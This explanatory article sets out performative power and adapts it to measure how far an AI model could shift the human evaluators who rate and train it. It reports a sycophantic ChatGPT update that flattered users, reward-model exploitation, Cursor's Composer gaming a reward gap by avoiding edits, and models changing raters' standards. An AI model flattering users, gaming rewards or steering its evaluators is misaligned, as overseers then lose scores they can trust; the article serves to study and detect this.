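# Performative power as a measure of how far an AI system can shift its own evaluators

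## How human judgments train AI models, and how predictions change what they predict

Performative power, a concept from machine learning theory, measures how far the operator of an algorithm could change the people the algorithm acts on. Researchers introduced it in 2022 to study digital platforms. For example, a video site that predicts what people want to watch also influences what they go on to watch. AI models such as ChatGPT can influence their users in a similar way. Some of the people who read a model's answers are also evaluators, meaning that developers use their ratings, choices or corrections to assess the model or train later versions. If a model shifts an evaluator's standards, the evaluator will score that model and its successors by the shifted standards.

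### From ratings to a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which leaves it fluent but often unhelpful. Developers then train it on example answers. Good examples are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or tact there is no single correct answer. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, which is the starting point of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026).

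Evaluators compare two or more answers to the same prompt. From their choices developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and that stands in for the evaluators from then on. The usual assumption, which dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties the numbers to the choices like this:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

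Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-reward answer about a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for differing too much from the starting model, because optimising heavily for reward tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

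The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Liu and colleagues treat this as a technical limit on what can be learned from comparisons, but it also limits which changes in evaluators can be detected. If an evaluator grows stricter about everything by the same amount, their choices stay exactly the same, so the change cannot show up in the reward model. Coming to value confidence over accuracy does change an evaluator's choices, and the reward model will change with them.

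The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and trained a reward model on their rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training on a small group's preferences can therefore affect that group's ratings more than a hundredfold difference in size. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of this group, mostly contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

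Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and critique candidate replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

### Ratings collected once, and ratings collected again

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines offline training as training on a set of preferences that developers gathered beforehand. In online training, they gather more along the way. A change in the evaluators can therefore affect training only if developers collect ratings after it. In offline training, the model can still exploit a flaw in the reward model, but it cannot alter the ratings already collected. InstructGPT was close to this case. Its designers noted that they could repeat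 the cycle of comparing and training indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from early versions of the model, and they used no data from customers running the system in production.

In the experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), simulated robots and game-playing programs did poorly when all the human comparisons were collected at the start rather than throughout training. As a program learns, it gets into situations that the early comparisons never covered, where the learned reward captures only part of what people wanted. Maximising that partial reward sometimes produced bizarre behaviour.

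Anthropic had a related problem with language models, because its reward models were less reliable at high scores, where they had seen few examples. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the response. Roughly every week, the researchers had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current model, then retrained both the language model and the reward model with the new comparisons added. To test whether fresh data helped beyond simply adding more, they trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came only from the early models, and the other also included comparisons from later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Better data is the simplest explanation, but the result would have looked the same if months of exposure had accustomed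 the crowdworkers to the newer models' style.

In online training, fresh ratings correct a reward model that has become outdated, but they are also the only way the trained model's effect on its evaluators can influence its reward.

Several companies have since trained models on feedback from the public as well as from paid raters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot leave on about 0.1 percent of its messages. In an update of April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as a reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new signal, together with other changes, probably contributed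 by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. All of this could have happened without the model changing anyone, because people may already have liked agreeable answers and training on their feedback would then have rewarded the model for giving them.

The shortest feedback loops are in programming tools. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for making no suggestion. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 0.25. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and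 collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Some of that gain plausibly came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected, rather than from making better ones.

Jain called this approach unusual and wrote that most other providers relied on fixed datasets or paid raters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that by March 2026 Cursor had applied it to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, with a new version as often as every five hours. At one point Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. The engineers noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. This behaviour came from a gap in the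 scoring rule, and the users' standards may well not have changed. But the same kind of training could also lead a model to exploit other gaps without anyone planning it, including by influencing the users.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The idea that a prediction can change what it predicts is much older than machine learning. If a navigation service forecasts a jam on one road and drivers go another way, the road empties and the forecast defeats itself. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, so the prediction helps to fulfil itself. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), uses the word performativity for the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. The word extends naturally to a deployed model's influence on what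 people judge it by.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, thought in 1928 that this influence made economic forecasting impossible. Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, any economic forecast with enough authority would change what businesses and households did, and that change would make the forecast wrong.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, asked whether a public forecast can come true when it influences the outcome. A published poll, for example, can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. All three distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which influence nothing. They showed that a public forecast can be correct if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. In that case, at least one forecast between the lowest and the highest possible must equal the outcome it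 causes. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

Suppose that 80 percent of drivers would take a bridge if the forecast for it were zero, and that each extra percentage point in the forecast deters 0.6 percent of drivers. A forecast of 80 percent would then be wrong, because only 32 percent would take the bridge, but a forecast of 50 percent would be exactly right. Morgenstern's objection fails in this case. However, the forecast of 50 percent is right partly because it was published, and checking only its accuracy would not reveal that it had changed any driver's decision. High scores from human evaluators may likewise partly reflect an AI system's influence on those evaluators.

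Machine learning took up the subject late. Its standard theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source that models cannot affect, and a formal alternative appeared only in 2020. Morgenstern worried about one authoritative forecast for a whole economy, whereas the newer theory concerns systems that produce a separate output for each person, such as recommendation systems and chatbots, whose effects add up across the population.

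### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that a model changed its evaluators means comparing what they did with what they would have done under another model. Statisticians make such comparisons using potential outcomes. A person's potential outcome under an action is the data that person would produce if someone took the action, whether or not anyone does.

Imagine four evaluators who will each spend a week with either assistant A or assistant B and then score one fixed essay, which neither assistant wrote, out of ten. Each evaluator has two potential scores:

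| Evaluator | Score after a week with A | Score after a week with B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Second | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |

The average treatment effect of using B instead of A is the average of the differences, which is half a point. This average counts the direction of each change, so the fourth evaluator's increased strictness partly cancels the others' increased leniency. Ignoring direction, the average change is a full point.

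Nobody sees the whole table, because each evaluator experiences only one of the two weeks. Researchers can instead assign people to A or B at random and compare the two groups' averages. This is unreliable with four people. If the first and fourth get A and the other two get B, the group averages are 7 and 6.5, and B seems to lower scores. With thousands of people, such chance imbalances mostly even out.

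Companies often run experiments like this. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of three versions that differed in how much weight their training gave to predicted "Love" reactions. Compared with the version that gave them no weight, the rate of these reactions was 9.7 percent higher with a moderate weight and 28 percent higher with a heavy one. If the starting rate was near the overall 0.1 percent, the larger increase is about three extra reactions per ten thousand messages. These are sound estimates of the average treatment effect on reactions, but they don't show whether any user's standards changed, because the messages differed too. The heavily weighted version wrote in a noticeably more positive, bubbly tone. In the imaginary experiment, everyone scores the same essay, so any difference in scores has to come from a change in the judges.

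### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a predictive model's success into two parts. Learning is the improvement a new model would achieve on the population as it stands under the current model, if people stayed as they are. Steering is the improvement that comes from people changing in response to the new model, in ways that make the data easier to fit. A music service can learn that a listener likes jazz, or it can play so much jazz that the listener comes to like it, and its predictions improve either way. People's responses can also make predictions worse, as when drivers avoid a road because a forecast predicted heavy traffic there.

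The usual measures of performance don't distinguish between predicting people better and making people more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, illustrate this with a news recommender rewarded for accurately predicting clicks. Its designers want it to understand readers better, but its score also rises if readers with hard-to-predict tastes leave, or if the tastes of those who stay change to become more predictable. A chatbot's average rating could also rise in either of these ways, but only the second involves a change in an evaluator. Krueger and colleagues add that the problem can arise wherever training uses human feedback, since one way to satisfy people's preferences is to make them easier to satisfy.

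A model's influence on its evaluators can be legitimate. People change their minds when they meet a good argument, and a student who has worked with a careful tutor may rightly become harder to please. But whether or not a change is welcome, its size poses a problem for anyone who relies on the scores, because they need to know how much of a model's score could come from changing the people who score it.

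## What performative power measures and what has been proved about it

For digital platforms, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a number of this kind. They had antitrust authorities in mind, whose usual measures work badly on services that cost nothing. One standard measure is how far a firm can raise its price above its costs, but a free video site has no price. Market share is another, and it gives a dormant account the same weight as a daily user. Hardt and colleagues proposed measuring how much people change when the firm changes its algorithm:

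$$P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} A(f), \qquad \text{where} \quad A(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

### Reading the definition

The population $\mathcal{U}$ consists of $n$ people who interact with the firm, such as the viewers of a video site or the people who make its videos. The data point $z(u)$ is whatever the investigator records about person $u$ under present conditions, such as weekly hours spent on one genre. An action $f$ is typically the release of a particular model, and the action set $\mathcal{F}$ contains every action the firm could take at that moment. The potential outcome $z_f(u)$ is the same record under action $f$. The metric $\mathrm{dist}$ gives the distance between two data points, which for hours is the absolute difference. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in a person's behaviour, and dividing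 the sum by $n$ averages over people, so $A(f)$ is the average change that action $f$ would cause. The supremum is the largest of these averages across all the actions, or the value they approach if no single action reaches it.

Suppose a site could make three changes to its ranking, which would shift viewing of the genre by an average of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25 hours per viewer. Its performative power $P$ is then 0.4 hours, the largest of the three. An investigator who has tested only the 0.1-hour change knows that $P$ is at least 0.1, and further tests can raise that bound but not lower it. Any well-measured effect of a single available action is therefore a lower bound on $P$. An upper bound is much harder to establish because it requires an argument about every available action, including untested ones.

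A lower bound for part of a population also gives a lower bound for the whole. Distances are never negative, so an action that shifts a tenth of the viewers by two hours each shifts the whole population by at least 0.2 hours on average. For the same reason, opposite changes don't cancel, so the four evaluators in the earlier example would contribute a full point to $P$ rather than half a point.

The formula doesn't include the firm's goals. A site that shifts its viewers by accident has as much power as one that does so deliberately, so an investigator need not know what the algorithm optimises or whether it succeeds. The formula also doesn't include the mechanism. If viewers watch more of a genre, the extra hours count the same whether they have come to like it or the site has hidden everything else. The investigator therefore doesn't have to model the market. If a regulator overlooks a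 competitor, for instance, the measured changes will still be smaller because viewers are free to leave.

Because the definition is this general, $P$ doesn't distinguish harm from benefit. Hardt and colleagues treat high $P$ as a warning sign that a market deserves a closer look, and hold that a finding of harm needs further argument. The value of $P$ also depends on the metric. If the distance between two videos reflects what it costs to make one instead of the other, $P$ measures a burden on the people who make them. A distance based on viewers' welfare could give a very different number for the same site. A company's performative power is therefore defined only for a given population, data, metric and action set. *An engine not a camera* (2024) specified all four for a search engine, in what it presents as the first proof that the measure works in practice.

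### Performative risk

The theory behind $P$ comes from a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues published in 2020. The framework centers on the distribution map, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the data distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that results from deploying it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to customers whom its model rates as risky. The higher rates cause some extra defaults, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ includes them. In the basic framework, a given model always leads to the same data distribution, whatever the bank used before.

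Write $R(\phi, \theta)$ for the average loss, or error, of model $\theta$ on the data that appear under model $\phi$. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

$$PR(\theta) = R(\theta, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

A small example shows how this differs from ordinary error. A music service predicts that each of its 100 listeners will play a certain jazz track with the same probability $\theta$, and it displays the track more prominently when $\theta$ is higher. Twenty listeners always play the track and twenty never do. Each of the other sixty plays it if $\theta$ exceeds a personal threshold, and these thresholds are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The share of listeners who play the track is therefore $0.2 + 0.6\theta$. The loss for each listener is the squared difference between $\theta$ and the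 outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the listener plays the track and 0 otherwise.

If the service predicts 0.5, half of the listeners play the track and the average loss is 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because no other prediction would do better on the data it produces. But if the service predicts 1, eighty listeners play the track and only the twenty who refuse add to the loss, so the average is 0.2. A prediction of 0 gives the same average loss. These two predictions are performatively optimal, meaning that they have the lowest performative risk.

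A service that only retrained on fresh data would never find this out. Starting from a prediction of 1, it would observe that 80 percent of listeners played the track and predict 0.8, then observe 68 percent and predict 0.68. Its predictions would keep falling towards one half, which in this example has the highest performative risk of any prediction.

Hardt and colleagues separate learning from steering by adding and subtracting the same term:

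$$PR(\theta) = R(\phi, \theta) + \big(R(\theta, \theta) - R(\phi, \theta)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the model now in use. Learning lowers the first term, and steering lowers the bracketed term. When the music service raises its prediction from 0.5 to 1, its loss on the listeners as they were rises from 0.25 to 0.5, because it is completely wrong about half of them. Thirty listeners then change what they play, which lowers the loss by 0.3. The service ends up with a loss of 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 it started with, even though it predicts the original listeners less accurately.

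### How much steering can gain

Proposition 1 of *Performative Power* limits what an operator can gain in this way. It compares two models. The first, $\theta_{SL}$, comes from ordinary supervised learning, which minimises the loss on data collected under some earlier model $\phi$. The other, $\theta_{PO}$, is performatively optimal. Let $L$ be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit of distance. If $P$ is the operator's performative power with all the possible models as the action set, then

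$$PR(\theta_{SL}) \le PR(\theta_{PO}) + 4LP$$

The proof, slightly shortened here, has three steps.

First, the data distributions under any two models are at most $2P$ apart in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving each person's data point to where it would be under a model $\theta$ turns the present distribution into the one under $\theta$. By the definition of $P$, the points move at most $P$ on average. Going from one model's data back to the present data and then to another model's data therefore moves them at most $2P$ on average.

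If the data distribution changes while the model stays fixed, the model's average loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two distributions, and so by at most $2LP$.

The last step applies this twice:

$$PR(\theta_{SL}) \;\le\; R(\phi, \theta_{SL}) + 2LP \;\le\; R(\phi, \theta_{PO}) + 2LP \;\le\; PR(\theta_{PO}) + 4LP$$

The middle inequality holds because $\theta_{SL}$ is by definition the best model on the old data. The bound adds $2LP$ twice, once because the supervised model is now evaluated on the data it produces instead of the old data, and once because the optimal model might do that much worse on the old data than on the data it produces.

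With $L = 1$ and $P = 0.05$, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. If ordinary training leads to a loss of 0.30 after deployment, steering with the available models cannot bring it below 0.10. The three steps hold even if the loss doesn't measure accuracy, so the same limit applies to any score that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

The real gain can be far smaller than the limit. When the music service predicts 0.5, it can change the behaviour of at most thirty listeners in a hundred, so $P = 0.3$. Squared loss on outcomes of 0 or 1 gives $L = 1$, so the proposition allows a gain of 1.2, but the actual gain is 0.05. Some of this slack disappears if the old data come from the model now in use, because each distance in the last step is then at most $P$ and the limit halves to $2LP$. The rest remains because people can change a great deal without becoming easier to predict. Hardt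 and Mendler-Dünner also note that the limit need not be tight. A low $P$ therefore rules out large gains from steering, but a high $P$ does not guarantee them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare an operator with no performative power to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price, who can only make the best of existing conditions.

### Power and sensitivity

Perdomo and colleagues already had a measure of how strongly data respond to models. They call a distribution map $\epsilon$-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

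$$\mathcal{W}(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \epsilon \, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is the Wasserstein distance. They used it to prove when repeated retraining settles down. If the loss is well behaved and $\epsilon$ is small enough, each round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point by a constant factor. For the music service $\epsilon$ is 0.6, and the distance from one half shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.18.

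This constant is a rate of change per unit of the model's parameters, so it depends on how the model is parameterized. If the music service expressed its predictions as percentages, $\epsilon$ would drop from 0.6 to 0.006 while $P$ stayed at 0.3. Even with a low $\epsilon$, the total effect can be large if the operator can choose from a wide range of parameters.

Sensitivity also compares whole distributions, while $P$ measures changes in individuals. Suppose a new model turned a thousand jazz fans into metal fans and a thousand metal fans into jazz fans. The distribution of tastes would not change, so the Wasserstein distance would be zero, but all two thousand people would count towards $P$. An investigator who wants to know whether particular people have changed needs $P$, or at least repeated data on the same people.

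### People who change in order to win

Proposition 1 takes $P$ as given. To find what determines its size, Hardt and colleagues used strategic classification, a setting in which people change their own features to win a favourable prediction. For example, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's prospects.

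In the single-firm version, the firm accepts or rejects each person. Acceptance is worth $\gamma$ to the person, and the best alternative elsewhere is worth $\beta$. The surplus $\Delta\gamma$ is $\gamma - \beta$, or zero if the alternative is better. People know the firm's rule exactly. They change their features to be accepted if the cost is no more than $\Delta\gamma$, and they choose the lowest-cost change that works. The cost behaves like a distance and is always measured from a person's original features. The change doesn't affect what the firm is trying to predict, so in this model the new books don't change the student's prospects.

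Under these assumptions nobody ever moves further from their original features than $\Delta\gamma$ can pay for, either now or after any new rule. A person's present and future features are therefore at most $2\Delta\gamma$ apart in cost. Hardt and colleagues convert cost into distance with a constant that they again call $L$, though it is a different one, the largest possible ratio of distance to cost. The result is

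$$P \le 2L\,\Delta\gamma$$

For example, a lender might accept applicants with a credit score of at least 60. If raising a score by one point takes one unit of effort, and the loan is worth ten units more than the next best offer, the bound is 20 points. If a rival improves its offer and narrows the gap to two units, the bound falls to four points, and if the offers become equally good, it falls to zero. In this model, even a firm that serves everyone has no performative power if its service is no better than the alternative.

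A lender that applies one rule to everybody will usually fall well short of the bound. Suppose it raises the required score to 70. Applicants who started with scores between 60 and 65 now have to gain at least five points. If they make up a fifth of the population, $P$ is at least one point. Applicants with 90 points don't need to do anything and those with 30 have no reason to try, so neither group adds to $P$.

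Personalization removes this limitation. If the lender can recognise each applicant by something the applicant cannot change, and can apply any rule to each of them, it can set each person's requirement at the furthest point that person is willing to reach. Hardt and colleagues prove that $P$ then equals the average distance from people's present features to those points. For the lender, that is at least ten points per applicant. The result depends on a very permissive action set, which includes rules no lender would want, such as accepting an applicant only if their score falls by ten points.

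The same example connects power with harm. Assume that an applicant with an original score of 60 is as likely to repay as to default, so a lender who ignored people's responses would require a score of 60. A lender who anticipates those responses will raise the requirement by $\Delta\gamma$, to 70. Only applicants who started at 60 or above will then make the effort to qualify, so the lender accepts the people it wanted. For an applicant who started at exactly 60, the effort of qualifying uses up the whole surplus, leaving them no better off than with the rival's offer.

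### Competition

With two firms, performative power can fall to zero. Hardt and colleagues consider two firms that offer identical services and use a single threshold on a single feature. People switch freely and always choose the better deal. A firm earns as much from accepting a good applicant as it loses on a bad one, and its action set excludes thresholds at which it would lose money overall. Applicants with higher original scores are more likely to be good, and distances remain proportional to costs. Under these assumptions, if both firms have settled on the same threshold and neither can gain by moving alone, each has exactly zero performative power.

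If one firm raises its threshold, all its applicants go to the competitor, which still uses the old threshold, and their features don't change. A lower threshold would attract everyone and change how much effort people make, but the action set excludes it because it would let in enough bad applicants to cause a loss. The result resembles Bertrand competition, in which two sellers of identical goods are enough to drive profits to zero. It depends heavily on the exclusion of losses, because a firm whose investors would tolerate losses for a while could lower its threshold and would have positive power under otherwise identical conditions.

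In another of their models, people choose among $C$ firms with equal probability, so each firm has at most $1/C$ of the power that a monopolist would have. As $C$ grows, the firms' shared equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point, whereas firms that colluded would choose a performatively optimal one.

In the music example, two services are enough. Suppose both predict 0.5 and each one's loss is calculated over all listeners. If only one switched to predicting 1, the share of listeners who play the track would rise only to 65 percent, and that service's loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.35. If both switched together, each one's loss would fall to 0.2. Firms that each have little power can therefore have a lot together, and measuring them one at a time would not reveal this.

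How far these results apply outside the model depends on how well the model describes people. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the area, contrasts strategic models, which start from what people want, with performative prediction, which only assumes that data respond smoothly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review well-known objections to the strategic version. It predicts sudden jumps in behaviour at the threshold, which observers often don't find in practice. Its stable points can also disappear as soon as some fraction of people don't act strategically. These objections don't apply to Proposition 1, because its proof makes no assumption about why people change. The findings on outside options, personalization and competition are better read as showing whether each factor raises or lowers $P$ than as estimates of its size.

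### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use the 2022 definition unchanged or develop the theory around it. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), on the long-term fairness of automated decisions, cites it as the measure of an algorithm's ability to influence behaviour. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works on performative prediction and observed that practitioners had no simple way to judge how serious the problem is in a given case. They propose a matrix that compares the strength of a model's influence with its impact to guide how much intervention the model needs.

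*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) studies how an institution can let people believe that it uses one model while another decides their outcomes. People then adapt to the model they believe in. The paper does not compute $P$, but the definition could cover this deception, because an action can be an announcement as well as a deployment. This form of influence is easy to overlook when the action set contains only models.

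*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well models generalise when people react to them, and it contains the closest relative of $P$ in this newer work. In its example, a company tests a route planner on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The paper's error guarantees depend on the share of test drivers who changed their route because of the predictions. For a single action, the average in the definition of $P$ equals this share if any change counts as a distance of one.

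In the worst case Rodemann and colleagues consider, the test drivers behave as predicted because of the predictions, and the wider population does the opposite. The planner would then look accurate in the trial just before it failed. They also applied their bounds to German labour market records from 1975 to 2017, with the example of a job centre that sends people to training if a model predicts long-term unemployment. The more people the centre sends, the more it changes the population the model is meant to predict, and the weaker the guarantee on the model's error becomes.

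## Applying the measure to the people who score a model

No published work seems to define performative power with evaluators as the population. The adaptation here starts from the 2022 definition and draws on several related studies.

The closest of these, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), proposes estimating how a recommender would change its users' preferences before it is released. The method compares those preferences with the ones the same users would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random. It calculates the value of each item a user chooses under both sets of preferences and adds up the differences. In simulations, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement did 35 percent worse on this measure than one based only on users' current wishes. However, the users were artificial,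 and the measure describes the shift caused by one recommender, not the largest shift that any available recommender could cause.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model a person whose judgments an AI system can change, which is closer to the case of evaluators. They aim to show which training objectives reward such changes, not to measure their size.

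### Filling in the definition

The population is now a group of evaluators. As before, $A(f)$ is the average change that action $f$ would cause, and $P$ is the largest value of $A(f)$ over the action set.

The data point $z(u)$ lists the ratings evaluator $u$ would give a set of anchor items after a set period, such as a month, with the current model. Anchor items are answers or texts that stay the same from one session to the next. The potential outcome $z_f(u)$ lists the ratings the same person would give on the same date if they had spent that period with model $f$ instead. Each entry is the person's average rating over many imagined attempts, so a careless click does not count as a change of mind. The distance between $z(u)$ and $z_f(u)$ is the average absolute difference per item, in rating points.

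The action set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the models that training could produce from the current one with the developer's data, algorithm and computing budget. The usual penalty for differing too much from the starting model shrinks this set in practice, which cannot raise $P$.

Developers can also influence evaluators without changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes interfaces and rater training that lead people to state their preferences in the form a learning algorithm assumes, while leaving what they want unchanged. An action set that contains only models excludes these methods, which is appropriate for measuring what a training process could do by itself but understates the power of the company running it. If the action set included them, $P$ would count changes in stated preferences as fully as changes in what people want, because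 it depends only on ratings.

The length of the period matters too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a theoretical loop in which users pick their favourite among several outputs and the next model trains on their picks. After each round, users' preferences move a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the new model's average output. Preferences in this theory are vectors of length at most one, so the choice between two models can make a difference of at most $2\beta$ in a single round. If $\beta$ is 0.05, that is at most 0.1, while two preference vectors can be up to 2 apart. But if the average output stayed the same for twenty rounds, preferences would cover 64 percent of the distance to it. Wei and colleagues prove that if the model trains only on users' picks, an item with a large enough head start eventually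 crowds out all the others, both in the model's output and in users' preferences. They assume the drift in preferences and do not observe it, but the example shows why an action should mean a deployment of stated length or a whole training run, not a single update.

The 2022 definition compares every action with present conditions, so two models that shift evaluators equally far in the same direction have no power relative to each other. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests AI models as legal decision tools, defines a judge's persuadability as the extent to which its decisions depend on which AI advocates present the arguments. This measure has a similar ambiguity, since two equally successful advocates produce a score of zero even if both were very persuasive. Measuring how far the current model has already shifted its evaluators requires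 setting $z(u)$ to the ratings they would give without any exposure to it. If no available model, including the current one, shifts ratings by more than $P_0$ on average from this unexposed baseline, then ratings under the current model and any replacement differ by at most $2P_0$ on average.

### Why the items have to stay the same

A better answer earns a better rating from a judge who has not changed at all. To separate the two causes, write $S(\phi, \theta)$ for the average rating that model $\theta$'s answers would get from evaluators who have spent the period with model $\phi$. When $f$ replaces $\phi$, the average score changes by

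$$S(f,f) - S(\phi,\phi) = \big[S(\phi,f) - S(\phi,\phi)\big] + \big[S(f,f) - S(\phi,f)\big]$$

The first bracket compares two models' answers using the same evaluators, and the second compares two sets of evaluators on the same answers. Suppose the current model averages 7.0 and its successor averages 7.8, but evaluators who had only worked with the current model would have given the successor 7.5. Better answers then account for 0.5 points and changed evaluators for 0.3. Ordinary ratings show only the total of 0.8. The recommender study by Carroll and colleagues isolates an effect like the second bracket by valuing the same chosen items under two sets of preferences.

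Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings. A stricter reviewer joined in May, and the raw scores stopped improving. The two main reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches of recordings. After a correction for each reviewer's severity, the scores showed that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. Even careful corrections can miss a change in the reviewers, however, if all of them change together.

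The correction compares reviewers within the batches they shared, and it assumes that each person's severity stays constant. If both reviewers had become half a standard deviation more lenient, it would have credited the agent with half a standard deviation of extra improvement. An AI system that influenced all its evaluators in the same way would cause this error. Zhang and Esposito had some outside evidence that the improvement was real, since support tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The reviewers could also have rescored a few old recordings, which would have tested directly whether they had become more lenient.

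Unchanged models can serve as approximate anchors for detecting shifts in evaluators' standards. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They used only fixed model versions. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But visitors write their own prompts, which may become harder in ways that statistical controls miss, so Chen and colleagues recommend fixed pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter anchor.

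The result also depends on the form of the judgment. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters had become much less willing to accept the answers, though their preferences between them had hardly changed. This would have little effect on a reward model trained only on comparisons, but a developer who discards every answer that people call unacceptable would notice it at once. Evaluators should therefore judge the anchor items in the same form that training uses. If training uses both forms, they can give both judgments on every pair.

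### The scored party moves the scorer

In strategic classification, people change their features to gain something, such as a loan. When people evaluate an AI model, the model receives the score and the people giving it are the ones who change. A contractor who comes to prefer confident answers usually earns the same pay as before, and may not have decided to change.

A different part of the training loop does resemble the original setting. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats the reward model as the classifier and the language model as the party that adapts to it. Each reward model is used to train a new language model, whose answers form the data for the next reward model. A small change in the reward model can produce a very different language model, so the usual guarantee that repeated retraining converges does not apply, even if human judgment stays the same.

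The definition of performative power still applies when people score the model instead of being scored by it, because it does not depend on how the model changes people. The proofs of the market theorems do not carry over, because they depend on why people change. A lender's power was limited because applicants would not put in more effort than the loan was worth. Evaluators have no such limit on effort, so that proof does not limit how far their standards can move. Two identical lenders had no power because applicants could leave for a better offer, but a contractor cannot leave a model that an employer has assigned.

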